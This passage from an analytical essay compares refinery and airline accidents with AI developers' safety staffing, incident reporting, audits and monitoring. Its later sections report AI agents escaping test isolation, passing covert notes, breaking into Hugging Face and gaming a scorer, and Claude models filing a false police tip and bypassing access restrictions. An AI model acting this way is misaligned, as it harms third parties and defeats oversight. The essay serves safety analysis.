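| Share of all staff | 10% | 5% | Halved |
| Safety staff per yearly release | 25 | About 21 | Down by a sixth |
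| Average weeks between releases | 13 | About 4 | Down by two-thirds |

The company could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety staff, while a critic could truthfully object that it had halved their share of the workforce. The share is the weaker measure here. If most of the new employees sell the product, they don't create new models for the 250 safety staff to test. Some sales jobs do create work for safety staff, though. Denain and Hutcheson found rapid growth in technical jobs that help customers build AI into their businesses, and each such project could give a model new data or tools.

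Staff per release is a better measure because it compares staff with workload. It fell by only a sixth, but it gives every release equal weight, and a small update may need far less checking than a model that can act on its own. When ValuJet resumed flying in September 1996, it started with up to nine aircraft and one DC-9 configuration, down from eleven configurations. An AI developer's workload similarly depends on how many combinations of model, tools and access it has to check.

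The size of a safety staff doesn't determine how much time it has to test a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

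A company may shorten its testing period because of production pressure or because its tools have improved. The dates on which testers found problems would help show which. Two weeks may be enough if serious findings usually come in the first three days and then stop, but if testers are still finding serious problems on the last day, the company has stopped too early, however many people took part. Hiring more testers speeds up only the tests that people can run in parallel, not one that requires watching a model over weeks of use.

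### Counting the code

The number of releases also leaves out changes inside the company. AI developers write software to train, test and run their models, and a fault in it could disable a safeguard or give a model access that nobody intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's production systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

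Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported from the S-1 that in the next quarter, the three months to 30 September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If this figure and the previous quarter's measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, far faster than a company could recruit and train reviewers.

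If the developer in the example had the smaller, eightfold increase in code per engineer, and its engineering staff grew fivefold along with the rest of the company, it would produce 40 times as much code. It has 2.5 times as many safety staff, so there would be 16 times as much code per safety employee. With the 45-fold increase, there would be 90 times as much.

The amount of code is an imperfect measure of how much needs checking. Montoro notes that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and that the company does not disclose how much generated code goes into use without human editing. Much of the code may be for experiments that cannot affect anything important. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.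 That is less reassuring for reviewers, because code that adds little to productivity can still contain a fault.

Claude also does more than write code. According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), Claude takes part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development. In 26 percent of the tasks it reaches what the company calls AL4, where it leads the work under human supervision. As that share rises, supervisors have more decisions to check that they did not make themselves.

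### Three replies

Safety staff use AI too, so a fair comparison should speed up their work as well as the engineers'. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic staff, reported by The Decoder, the median respondent estimated that the company's newest model multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the 250 safety staff in the example worked four times as fast, they would do the work of 1,000 people at the old pace, or 83 for each release instead of 25. But there would still be four times as much code as before for each of those 1,000. Whether AI makes up for growth depends heavily on which work the safety staff need to check.

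Review capacity also depends on whether the checks are independent. According to Montoro, Anthropic uses Claude for automated evaluations, safety audits and code review as well as for writing the code. A model may overlook faults in its own work or in that of a closely related model. A developer could test for this by planting known faults in the code and recording how many the reviewers catch with and without AI. The catch rate would be a leading indicator of the kind Rasmussen recommended, and a better measure of capacity than the number of reviews.

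Another reply is that people outside the safety teams do much of the safety work. This is a good objection to Olson's count, because a security engineer who restricts access to a model may prevent more harm than someone with "safety" in their job title. ValuJet also spread responsibility for safety widely, and its manual told station staff that everyone's safety depended on them. That was of little use at SabreTech, where the people packing the boxes had not been trained to recognize the hazard. The airline's representatives there had to watch the schedule as well as the quality of the work. An AI developer that wants credit for its product engineers' safety work should be able to show what they check, who trained them to do it, and whether they can delay a launch that their own manager wants.

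Research further complicates the ratios, because one result can serve every model. A better method of detecting when a model conceals its aims might help with twelve releases for little more work than with four, so dividing the number of researchers by the number of releases makes little sense. Testing work does grow with the number of releases, because each new model needs its own tests, and someone also has to check that an old research result still applies to it. A total headcount doesn't show whether testing has kept up. If 40 of the original 100 safety staff tested releases and 60 of the later 250 do, the number of testers per release has fallen from ten to five, although the number of researchers has more than tripled.

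### What an outsider should ask for

A regulator, investor or journalist who wants to know whether safety capacity is keeping up should therefore ask for separate counts of release testers, researchers, security staff and the people who can stop a launch, based on written definitions that stay the same from year to year. Part-time contributions could count as fractions of a full-time job. For each group, the company should also disclose how many people left during the year and how long the rest have worked there.

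These numbers mean little without a measure of the work. The most useful measures would be the number of releases and major changes of access or tools, the amount of AI-written code that entered production, and the share of that code that somebody other than its author reviewed. An outsider should also ask how many days testers had with the final version of each model and when they made their last serious finding. Computing power also limits how much testers can do, and companies can state how much they provide, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised a fifth of its computing power to one safety team.

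Nobody knows the right ratio, so the trend is more informative than the level. A fall in testers per release is a reason to ask for an explanation, and better tools may be a good one. A company that has to publish a ratio also has a reason to relabel jobs, so an auditor should be able to compare the reported totals with the work people actually do.

An outsider should also ask what has not been checked. The FAA's 1,471 inspections would have looked impressive in an annual report, but the agency's maintenance inspector for ValuJet had never completed an inspection of SabreTech, one of the airline's heavy maintenance contractors. A list of those contractors, with the date of the inspector's last completed inspection of each, would have shown the gap. An AI developer could make a similar list of its models, internal tools and contractors, with the date each was last inspected.

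Records of requests that the company turned down may be the hardest to obtain, but they are worth asking for because safety staff often know they are overstretched before any ratio shows it. If they asked for more people, more time or a later launch, the request and the reply would show what the company knew and why it refused. The Atlanta manager made such a request, and the reply relied on a staffing model that ignored the growth he was worried about.

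## The Texas City refinery explosion: judging safety from a good record

In July 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, told a visiting executive that the site's injury rate was its best ever. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the causes of the explosion. At its urging, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel reviewed safety management at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the causes itself.

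According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and forced open the relief valves, which emptied into a drum with a tall stack. The stack, a 1950s design, vented into the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapor off safely. Liquid shot out of the top and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

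### The record that managers trusted

BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of reportable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Three deaths at the site in 2004 barely affected the rate, because BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury and the version used by the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), left deaths out. The OSHA rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, and it determined 10 percent of the bonus, while cost targets determined 50 percent.

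A BP vice president told the CSB that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

A refinery can lower its injury rate by reducing slips, falls and vehicle crashes without repairing any level gauges. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases is a separate discipline called process safety. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. OSHA made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and it never selected Texas City for a comprehensive process safety inspection.

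BP already had several better indicators of the refinery's safety. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other releases of material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 percent to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager said this decline began when BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. No executive's pay depended on these figures.

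### Warnings from the same equipment

Earlier incidents had shown that the drum and stack were dangerous. The CSB documented eight serious ones between 1994 and 2004. Two included fires, and in six the stack released a cloud of flammable vapor at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, and BP investigated at most three of the eight. The CSB's report gives the number as none, two or three in different places. The companies recorded five as environmental releases and left the other three out of their databases.

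The tower had also overfilled before, though less dangerously. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose past the top of the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers stored this data, but managers never looked for overfilling in it. BP had software to alert managers when equipment went outside its safe limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature or set an upper limit for liquid in the tower. Operators had therefore grown used to overfilling.

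The CSB also blamed cost-cutting. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and BP called for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again for 2005. The training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. BP could have afforded to spend more, since the refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004.

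The two inquiries differ on how much spending cuts explain the explosion. The CSB found that cuts had impaired process safety, and an internal BP study had reached a similar conclusion in 2002. The Baker panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending to save money. The panel also found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. These weaknesses were probably necessary for the explosion, but they were too common to predict where it would happen. The leaks from one particular stack were a much more specific warning.

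### Indicators in four tiers

The CSB concluded that the whole industry lacked a good way to measure process safety, and it asked for a standard that included both lagging and leading indicators. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010, and the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes how it came about. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious unplanned releases of material, and Tier 2 counts smaller ones. Tier 3 counts challenges to safeguards, such as a tower exceeding its safe limit or a relief valve opening. Tier 4 measures the upkeep of the safety system, for example whether staff carry out inspections and training on time.

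Under this scheme, each overfilled startup would have been a Tier 3 event, and BP would have had a dozen or more to study before anyone died. The tiers resemble the nuclear approach that Rasmussen described, in which engineers check the safeguards because they can't wait for a disaster to test them.

Under the standard, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each plant, partly because a measure may not mean the same thing at every site. The public therefore sees mostly harm that has already happened, and the earliest warnings stay with the company, which has the most to lose from publishing them.

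### What a clean record can prove

Major explosions are so rare that a single refinery learns almost nothing from going without one, as a simple calculation shows. Refineries therefore have less of an advantage over AI developers than they appear to, even though they can learn from physical accidents and no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe to learn from.

Suppose that trials, such as years of operation or model releases, are independent and each has the same probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. The probability of *n* trials without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/*n*.

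Thirty years without a major explosion at a refinery therefore rule out only rates above roughly one every ten years, and forty model releases without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 7 percent per release. The table shows how poorly forty releases without a catastrophe separate a safe developer from a dangerous one.

| True risk per release | Chance that forty releases pass without catastrophe | Clean releases needed to rule out this risk |
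|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 13% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 2,995 |

A developer whose releases each carried a 1 in 100 risk of an accident would have a two-thirds chance of having no accidents in forty releases. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 releases without an accident, or 250 years at twelve releases a year.

The 7 percent figure is an upper limit on the chance that a typical release ends in catastrophe, not an estimate of it. There may be good reasons to put the chance far lower, such as tests showing that a model lacks the skills to do great damage, but the clean record adds little to that evidence.

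A developer could count conversations instead. With billions of them, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in each one would be tiny, but the future would be no safer. If *n* conversations have passed without catastrophe, that limit is 3/*n*, so the next *n* could still bring three catastrophes on average. The conversations are also not independent trials, because all those with the same model share its faults.

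Old industries can pool their records. The United States had about 144 refineries when the CSB wrote its report, so twenty years of operation would supply nearly 2,900 refinery-years. If no refinery had exploded in that time, the record would be almost long enough to rule out a rate of one explosion per 1,000 refinery-years. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they have done so for only a few years.

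Even the 7 percent limit is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that all forty releases repeat the same trial. A refinery restarts the same tower with much the same liquid, whereas a new model may have abilities, tools and access that earlier ones lacked. If the earlier models did no serious harm only because they weren't capable of it, their record gives no assurance about a model that is. In the worst case, the new model is the first trial of its kind, and one clean release would lower the upper limit only to 95 percent. Some harm might also take months to appear, so the trials of the newest models may have barely begun.

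Precursors can reveal risk that a clean record doesn't show. If one vapor cloud in ten ignited, six clouds in eleven years, as at Texas City, would mean a 47 percent chance of at least one explosion in that time. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a refinery could estimate the real rate from ignitions across the industry before it had an explosion of its own.

Judging the risk of a disaster from its precursors works only if the precursor is more common than the disaster and has a similar cause. Injuries are common, but they have different causes from explosions. Leaks are a better precursor because a cloud of vapor needs only a spark to explode. AI developers are at a disadvantage here. Engineers understand the steps from a leak to an explosion, but nobody has observed the steps from an AI agent cheating on a task to a catastrophe, or knows how often cheating would lead to one.

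### Counting incidents with AI agents

The nearest thing AI developers have to a refinery's list of leaks is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It collects cases in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR had found 44 by the summer of 2026. It rates each incident on two four-tier scales, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and one for deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review, but none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs.

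Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It also chose the eighteen from a larger pool, after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. The incidents are therefore neither a complete count nor a random sample, and METR does not report how many tasks agents completed without incident, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

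Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies' safety by these counts would put Anthropic, which disclosed the most, at the bottom, and a company could improve its position by disclosing less in its system cards. METR acknowledges that there may be much more serious incidents that companies did not report or notice.

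Better monitoring also raises the count. Suppose two companies run the same number of agents. One reviews a random 1 percent of its agents' work and finds five incidents, while the other reviews everything and finds 50. The first company probably has about 500 incidents, ten times as many as the second, but it reports only a tenth as many. An incident count therefore needs to come with the number of tasks the agents attempted and the share the company reviewed.

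Texas City shows how staff can lower the number of reported safety incidents without lying. They can file a vapor cloud as an environmental release, or not report an incident because they expect blame. In its business plan for 2005, the refinery warned that it was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". An AI developer could similarly file an agent's attempt to get around a restriction as a software bug.

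After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR urged companies to track such events systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Companies would then find it harder to decide alone what a serious incident was about, although they would still usually decide whether to disclose it.

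### What the law requires companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines require harm to have occurred: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is closer to a precursor and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

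The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

Both laws initially rely on the developer to discover an incident, connect it to its model and decide that it meets the definition. Most of METR's 44 incidents would probably fall outside both laws, because nobody was hurt and the agents did not defeat their monitors. In the refinery's terms, the laws mainly cover Tier 1 incidents. They also suit sudden events better than slow harms to users, which may have no date from which to count 15 days.

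A company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report and may honestly believe it has none. California plans to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027, which could reveal trends across the industry but would not show outsiders that a particular developer never reports anything. The state could learn more by also asking each company that reported nothing how it had looked for incidents.

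### Auditing the safeguards

Audits could supply leading indicators because they can be done before anything goes wrong. An auditor can test whether a monitor catches a staged attempt to evade it, or whether an access limit stops someone who tries to get past it. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior.

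BP also audited the refinery's process safety program in 2001 and 2004. Each audit took a week and concentrated on management systems instead of checking what workers did. The auditors found problems, including missing engineering documents for many relief valves, a gap the refinery had known about for around ten years. But no finding from either audit named the unit that later exploded.

Self-reported figures were even less reliable. The person responsible for appraising operators in that unit recorded every appraisal as complete, but an audit found that only a quarter of the operators received one each year. Managers also marked a program of emergency discussions as complete when no such program existed. An AI developer's checklist of finished safety tests could be wrong in the same way, so an auditor should repeat a sample of the tests.

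How much outsiders can check depends on the access they get. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also say that developers who let outsiders see private information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

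A developer could look safe by letting auditors examine its public products but not the models it uses internally, which Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. A published audit should list the safeguards that nobody tested and give the share of staged attacks that the tested safeguards stopped. It also needs an expiry date, because a change to the model or the software around it can make the result misleading within days or weeks.

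At Texas City, BP paid bonuses for low injury rates, and after a major fire in 2004 its own investigators warned that the incentives there "may encourage hiding mistakes". When BP stopped rewarding the completion of process safety tasks, staff completed fewer of them on time. An AI developer that paid its managers for low incident counts would probably get fewer incident reports. It would do better to reward them for testing safeguards on schedule and fixing the faults they find, and to treat a sudden drop in reported incidents as a reason to check the monitoring.

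## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: learning without physical damage

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation got past the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI's products kept working, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so OpenAI had nothing like an explosion to alert it to the breach.

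OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion nine days later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI has since published a detailed timeline, so outsiders can follow how a frontier developer noticed, understood and responded to a serious failure.

### From the first sign to the alert

Most of the dates come from two documents that OpenAI released on 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a technical report. The agents were copies of AI models working on separate training or test tasks, and OpenAI had not meant most of them to communicate. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI calls their message board.

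| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 54 |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | 22 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and begins repairs | 14 |
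| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | 12 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 11 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly | – |

The alert came 68 days after the first note, but staff had seen the activity after about 14 days. Better monitoring might have shortened that initial period. The remaining delay of about 54 days depended on what people in the company did once they knew.

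OpenAI's monitoring worked less well than the eight days between the intrusion and the alert suggest, because the alert was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating them, responders found Hugging Face credentials among stored files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have traced the attack eventually without OpenAI's help.

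OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had affected its data.

### Who knew about the message board

Structural secrecy fits the published record better than the other mechanisms that accident researchers describe. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in use in late May. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed on X in August that they had not known about the agents' covert communication at that point.

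OpenAI has not disclosed whether the team that saw the activity in May reported it to anyone. If the team did and the report went no further, the case closely matches Vaughan's account. If nobody thought the activity worth reporting, the case is closer to Turner's account, in which people see an event but misread it. A company could fix the first problem with shorter reporting lines, but to fix the second it would need a clearer idea of what staff should report.

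OpenAI itself points toward the second problem when it says that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that understanding it can take several specialist teams. Someone who trains models might see an agent cheating on a task, while someone in security might see unusual activity on a server. Each could deal properly with what they saw without anyone recognizing the whole problem.

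The events of 27 June are harder to excuse. A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious traffic, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board. So security responders failed to share information with each other, just as other teams had failed to share it with them.

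OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June. One possible reason for it is that tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have seemed to explain the alert, since people expect a hacking test to produce hacking. Downer argues that a warning can look like ordinary noise until the accident happens. That could excuse OpenAI for missing the note of 12 May, which was one odd file among many, but it does not excuse the decision in June, because the responders had by then identified agents communicating in a way that the test did not call for.

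Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes for Epoch AI that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, so people outside OpenAI also expected this capability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into systems. Because the isolation it needed depended on the result, it would have been safer to design for the worst result the test could produce.

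### The repair of 5 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the package store. The next day responders found that intruders had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and put a rebuilt store into service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by a different route just after midnight on 8 July, Universal Time, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

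The outage seems to have drawn attention away from the larger problem, as smaller problems did in the disasters Turner studied. It looked like a software security flaw, which responders know how to fix. Rebuilding the store also cleared the message board, the clearest sign of the larger problem. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old store's contents, which investigators could examine later.

The conditions that had led the agents to seek a way out remained. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The company had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products offer, and they rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. It had also trained the main model while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents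 for probing their surroundings and for communicating without permission, and wiping the board could not remove what the model had learned.

Nobody could test Rasmussen's claim that the Zeebrugge ferry would have capsized sooner or later anyway, whereas agents at OpenAI found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming.

The usual practice of repairing a fault and returning the system to service can therefore mislead an AI developer. Replacing a worn fuel coupling stops the leak, but an agent with an impossible task may well look for another way out after the developer closes the first one. Before resuming a test, a developer should know why the agents left and whether they are still trying to leave. It could rerun a small part of the test under much stricter isolation and count the attempts, including those that fail.

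According to the timeline, the rebuilt store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. OpenAI does not identify who or what made them. Anyone checking the repair would have seen the blocked attempts as proof that it worked. If agents made them, the attempts were also evidence that agents were still trying to get outside access.

### When cheating is ordinary

AI researchers have long known that models sometimes cheat by earning their reward in a way that their trainers did not intend, for instance by finding the answer online. They call this reward hacking. OpenAI says that all current frontier models do this and that it has patched most of the cases it has seen.

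During the training that contributed to the main model in the July incident, the cheating became more elaborate. Agents searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Somebody tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise, just as BP's injury rate barely reflected the deaths at Texas City in 2004.

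Familiarity with cheating may explain why nobody reacted as it grew worse, but the lack of reaction is only weak evidence of normalization of deviance. OpenAI discovered the rise only afterward, by searching its records, so nobody could have accepted it at the time. Normalization also requires a series of waivers, and the decision to let the test continue on 27 June is the only published decision that resembles one. It seems more accurate to say that OpenAI did not sort its models' cheating by severity. Adopting the four tiers that refineries use would be a reasonable remedy.

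Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI's shorter account concedes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says that they "could have".

There is even less evidence of production pressure. The tests resumed two days after OpenAI opened the security incident, but no published document shows that anyone cut a check short to meet a deadline. Safety work did compete with research. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Production pressure requires such competition, but this does not show that pressure influenced the decision to resume the tests.

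### What OpenAI changed

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI blocked the evaluation the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later, they found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of where its models were running, much as the FAA lacked current information about ValuJet's contractors.

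OpenAI's longer-term changes extend well beyond the package store. The company is strengthening the isolation around code that its models write, and is training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky methods. If this training works, the changes will address both why the agents left and how they did it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

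OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding by AI agents, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

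According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure.

The incident-response plan will now specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a genuine severe alert would be enough to stop a test.

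Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 11 July, agents posted working credentials where other agents could use them 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically. Anthropic already does something similar. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than paging someone, but the classifier can stop only the attempts it recognizes.

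The 30-minute rule applies to alerts from machines, but most of the 68 days passed after a person had noticed something. For sightings by employees, OpenAI promises only that staff will assess and escalate them "appropriately", and in late August it was still working out the severity levels. An auditor could check this part of the plan by asking an employee on a research team to report staged odd behavior by an agent in the usual way, then measuring how long the report takes to reach someone who could stop the agent's test.

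### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI's accounts leave out much of what accident investigators would want to know about the organization, including why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and what the team that saw the message board in May did next. They also leave out why the outage late on 4 July produced an alert only the following day, although that was a holiday weekend in the United States. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.

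OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't judge how clearly it had told the agents which methods were off limits. Forlini also found Hugging Face's account of the incident, published on 29 July, more technical than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had already asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

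METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior, but only from 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose and that began after most of the missed warnings. Their findings still changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating.

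The two explanations call for different remedies. Keeping the answers off the internet would have helped if the agents had been trying to get the answers, but it would do little to stop agents trying to deceive the scorer. The corrected explanation was published five weeks after OpenAI's first one, so a developer that settles on its lessons in the first few days may train its models against the wrong motive.

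### A false tip to the police

Hugging Face's security team noticed an intruder, but other outsiders may not notice what an AI model has done to them. On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's alert, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned about it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

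The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed any chance that the police would complain. Rasmussen observed that layers of protection often hide failures in this way. The filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic could not have checked it for signs of trouble.

The tip was one of several such actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

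Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of its incident. Because two companies have described the same precursor in different models, it is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's training. But the companies chose their own categories, and neither has shown how often its models persist in this way when nothing goes wrong.

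In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This control is simple to state and can take effect quickly, but customers will still use Claude on real websites, so Anthropic will need realistic copies of them to find out how Claude behaves there. It also has to check that tests meant to run without internet access really have none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in four earlier incidents, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet during tests, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without access.

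Anthropic identified three of those four incidents after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found that set only in August, while gathering files to share with METR, an outside organization. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

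### Records that the hazard can reach

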